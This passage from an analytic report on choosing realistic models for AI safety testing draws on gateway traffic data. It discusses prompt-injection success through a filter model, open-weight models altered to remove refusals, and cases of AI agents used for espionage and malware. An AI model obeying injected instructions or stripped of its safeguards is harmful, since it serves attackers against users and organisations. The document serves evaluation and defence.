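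None of these gateways represents the whole market. OpenRouter attracts developers who want to switch between models, and some of the models it offers are hard to get elsewhere. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) put OpenRouter's share of the world's tokens at 1–2% in February. If that share is still 2%, the open-weight traffic on OpenRouter is about 1.6% of the world's total. Databricks' figures cover only organisations that use its gateway. Vercel's July index, described in *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), counted only four Chinese developers as open-weight, so it may have understated the open-weight share.

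The gateways also miss conversations in the companies' own assistants. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, and Google reported over 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app. Both figures are more than a year old, and many people use both products. Still, someone who wants to know what most of the public encounters should probably test closed assistants, including the cheaper models that may answer free users.

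Token counts weight agents heavily, since agents repeatedly read the same material. On OpenRouter, agents accounted for 79% of tokens in November but 21% of requests. The average agent request in October carried 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as a request from a person.

The growth in open-weight traffic doesn't show that people mostly use models small enough for a laptop. In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week to 7 December, two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked first and second. The first processed 77.8 trillion tokens, almost eight times as many as Claude Opus 5.5. The top ten also included Kimi K3.1 Pro and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters. Qwen4 35B, which would fit on a good consumer graphics card when compressed, processed 0.5 trillion tokens, though it had only just been added. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had 46%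 of the year's open-weight tokens, so a benchmark meant to represent this traffic should include a DeepSeek model.

Small closed models seem more representative of gateway traffic. In the first half of September, OpenAI's cheap Luna and Nano models processed more than twice as many tokens on Vercel as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol combined, for about a ninth as much spending. A team that tested only Astra would not have tested the models that processed most of OpenAI's tokens there.

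Most spending goes to frontier models. Anthropic received 64% of the money spent through Vercel in August. In July, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens used for coding, but Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending on coding. Developers presumably pay more when a task is hard or mistakes would be serious, so spending is a rough indicator of what is at stake. It is rough partly because Vercel values tokens at list prices, and large customers may pay less.

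### Small models on devices and inside larger systems

Gateway figures leave out models that people run themselves, and small models are the easiest to run. In response to OpenRouter's 2025 report, a Hacker News commenter objected that use of small models could be growing on private machines even as their share of gateway traffic falls. Someone who appeared to speak for the report agreed.

There is some evidence of what people do with small models on their own devices. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, without a network connection. Two of the ten most downloaded models released in the year to August 2025 were compressed chat models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, packaged to run in browsers and on phones, and each had about 1% of downloads. These downloads show demand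 for models on small devices but not how many people use them. Use on companies' private servers leaves even less public evidence.

A model on a phone runs without a provider's filters, and nobody monitors its answers, so the bare model is a realistic target for a safety test. But the likely failures depend on the application. For the farmers, a wrong diagnosis is a bigger concern than help with fraud, so a general refusal benchmark would miss the main risk.

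Applications also use small models alongside frontier models. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* found that high-volume applications used more than 30 models on average. One may sort incoming requests, another summarise documents and a third check commands before an agent runs them. Such work increasingly goes to specialised models. One of these, TypeSafe AI's Jev, gives structured answers that software can act on instead of free text. Almost 13% of Vercel's paying teams used it within a day of its launch. According to SnipVote's *Jev is Vercel’s fastest-adopted AI model ever* (2026), Vercel itself replaced GPT-6 Luna with Jev for filtering harmful commands.

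A minor component can determine how safe the whole system is. Suppose a bank has a frontier model that reads customers' emails and obeys 5% of the malicious instructions that reach it. A small model screens the emails first:

attack success rate = share the filter misses × share the main model obeys

If the filter catches 90% of malicious emails, the rate is 0.10 × 5% = 0.5%. If it catches only a third, the rate is 0.67 × 5% = 3.3%, more than six times as high with the same frontier model. Such a drop in the filter's catch rate is plausible, because Young found one of about that size when a guard model was tested on new prompts instead of public ones. The true rate could be higher still, since an email that gets past the filter may also be more likely to fool the main model.

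If the bank routes 80% of requests to a small model that fails on 10% of them, and the rest to a frontier model that fails on 1%, the system fails on 8.2% of all requests. Testing only the frontier model would show a failure rate of 1%. The bank needs to test the complete system, and testing each component separately would help it find the cause of a failure.

### Altered copies and recorded misuse

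People also share copies of open-weight models whose safety behaviour they have deliberately weakened. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) found 8,608 Hugging Face repositories that appeared to contain such models, and tested 20 of the models on unsafe requests. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified ones. More than half of the models came in a format designed for consumer hardware.

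The repository count is an uncertain measure of how many altered models exist. The search keywords included role-play terms, so the search probably picked up some models built for fiction. It would also have missed any altered model with an innocuous description. Different repositories can contain compressed versions of the same model.

Size made little difference to compliance, and some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as ones with 70 billion. A small altered copy may therefore be a reasonable proxy for how willingly a larger one would answer, but it is a poor proxy for how useful the answers would be to a criminal, because larger models know more, as Dombrowski and colleagues found.

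The study measured availability and compliance, not misuse. Many people want fewer refusals for lawful purposes, such as writing fiction. The same Hacker News discussion cites OpenRouter's 2025 report, which put role-play at 52% of open-model use on the platform. However, gateway data contain almost nothing about altered models. Only one of the 529 models that OpenRouter offered in early October 2025 was uncensored.

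Providers of closed models can search their records for misuse and publish what they find. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic could reconstruct much of the campaign because the requests had passed through its own systems.

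Misuse of open-weight models usually becomes known only if investigators find evidence elsewhere. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that sent requests to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The investigators could identify the model because they had the malware, which contacted a copy hosted online. If the attackers had instead used a model on their own computer to write the malware, they might have left no trace of the model. The following month, the security firm ESET announced that it had found ransomware that ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss locally, but this turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University.

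Counting reported cases would be a bad way to estimate how misuse divides between open and closed models. Suppose criminals run 1,000 scams with closed models and 1,000 with downloaded ones. If providers detect and report 30% of the first group, and investigators trace 1% of the second to a particular model, the public record will contain 300 cases for closed models and 10 for open ones. Closed models would appear to account for 97% of the misuse, although they were used in only half of the scams. Comparisons between closed providers have the same weakness, because a company that monitors its users more carefully will find more misuse.

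The documented cases show that criminals and spies have used both closed and open-weight models. A government institute that wants to estimate present danger therefore has reason to test closed products with their safeguards in place and open-weight models with their safeguards removed. It should not use the number of published incidents to decide how much each counts in the estimate.

### Matching the target to a deployment

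Each kind of model is a realistic target for some deployments and a poor one for others:

| Model tested | Deployments it represents | Important omission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed frontier model, with its provider's safeguards | Premium assistants and expensive coding or office agents | Cheaper models that handle routine requests |
| Small closed model | High-volume business tasks, such as summaries and customer support | Difficult tasks that users send to stronger models |
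| Large open-weight model, through a hosted service | Much of the agent traffic on gateways | Local copies without the host's safeguards |
| Small open-weight model, run locally | Phones, laptops and offline applications | Products that add filters or other models |
| Altered open-weight model | Use by someone determined to avoid refusals | Ordinary use of the original |

The right version of a model to test also depends on the deployment. Gateway customers switch models quickly. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports that models on Vercel's gateway have a half-life of six weeks. If that means a model's traffic halves every six weeks, a study published three months after its tests would describe a model with less than a quarter of its earlier traffic. In July, 81% of Vercel's tokens went to models added to the gateway in the previous six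 months.

Some older models, especially cheap ones, keep their users. GPT-5 Nano, from a family OpenAI launched in August 2025, received 85% of the traffic that OpenAI added on Vercel in July 2026. Databricks still listed it separately in November, along with groups of older models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's Llama still had by far the most downloads of any Western open-weight family in late 2025, although Meta no longer updated it. Automated downloads may account for part of that lead.

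Old open-weight models can also stay in use longer than closed ones, because no provider can switch them off or fix them remotely. If a tester finds a serious flaw in a model built into a phone application, the flaw remains until someone updates the application and the user installs the new version. To find out how safe a banking application with a built-in copy of Gemma 3 is, the bank's fraud team should test that copy, even though Gemma 4 is newer.
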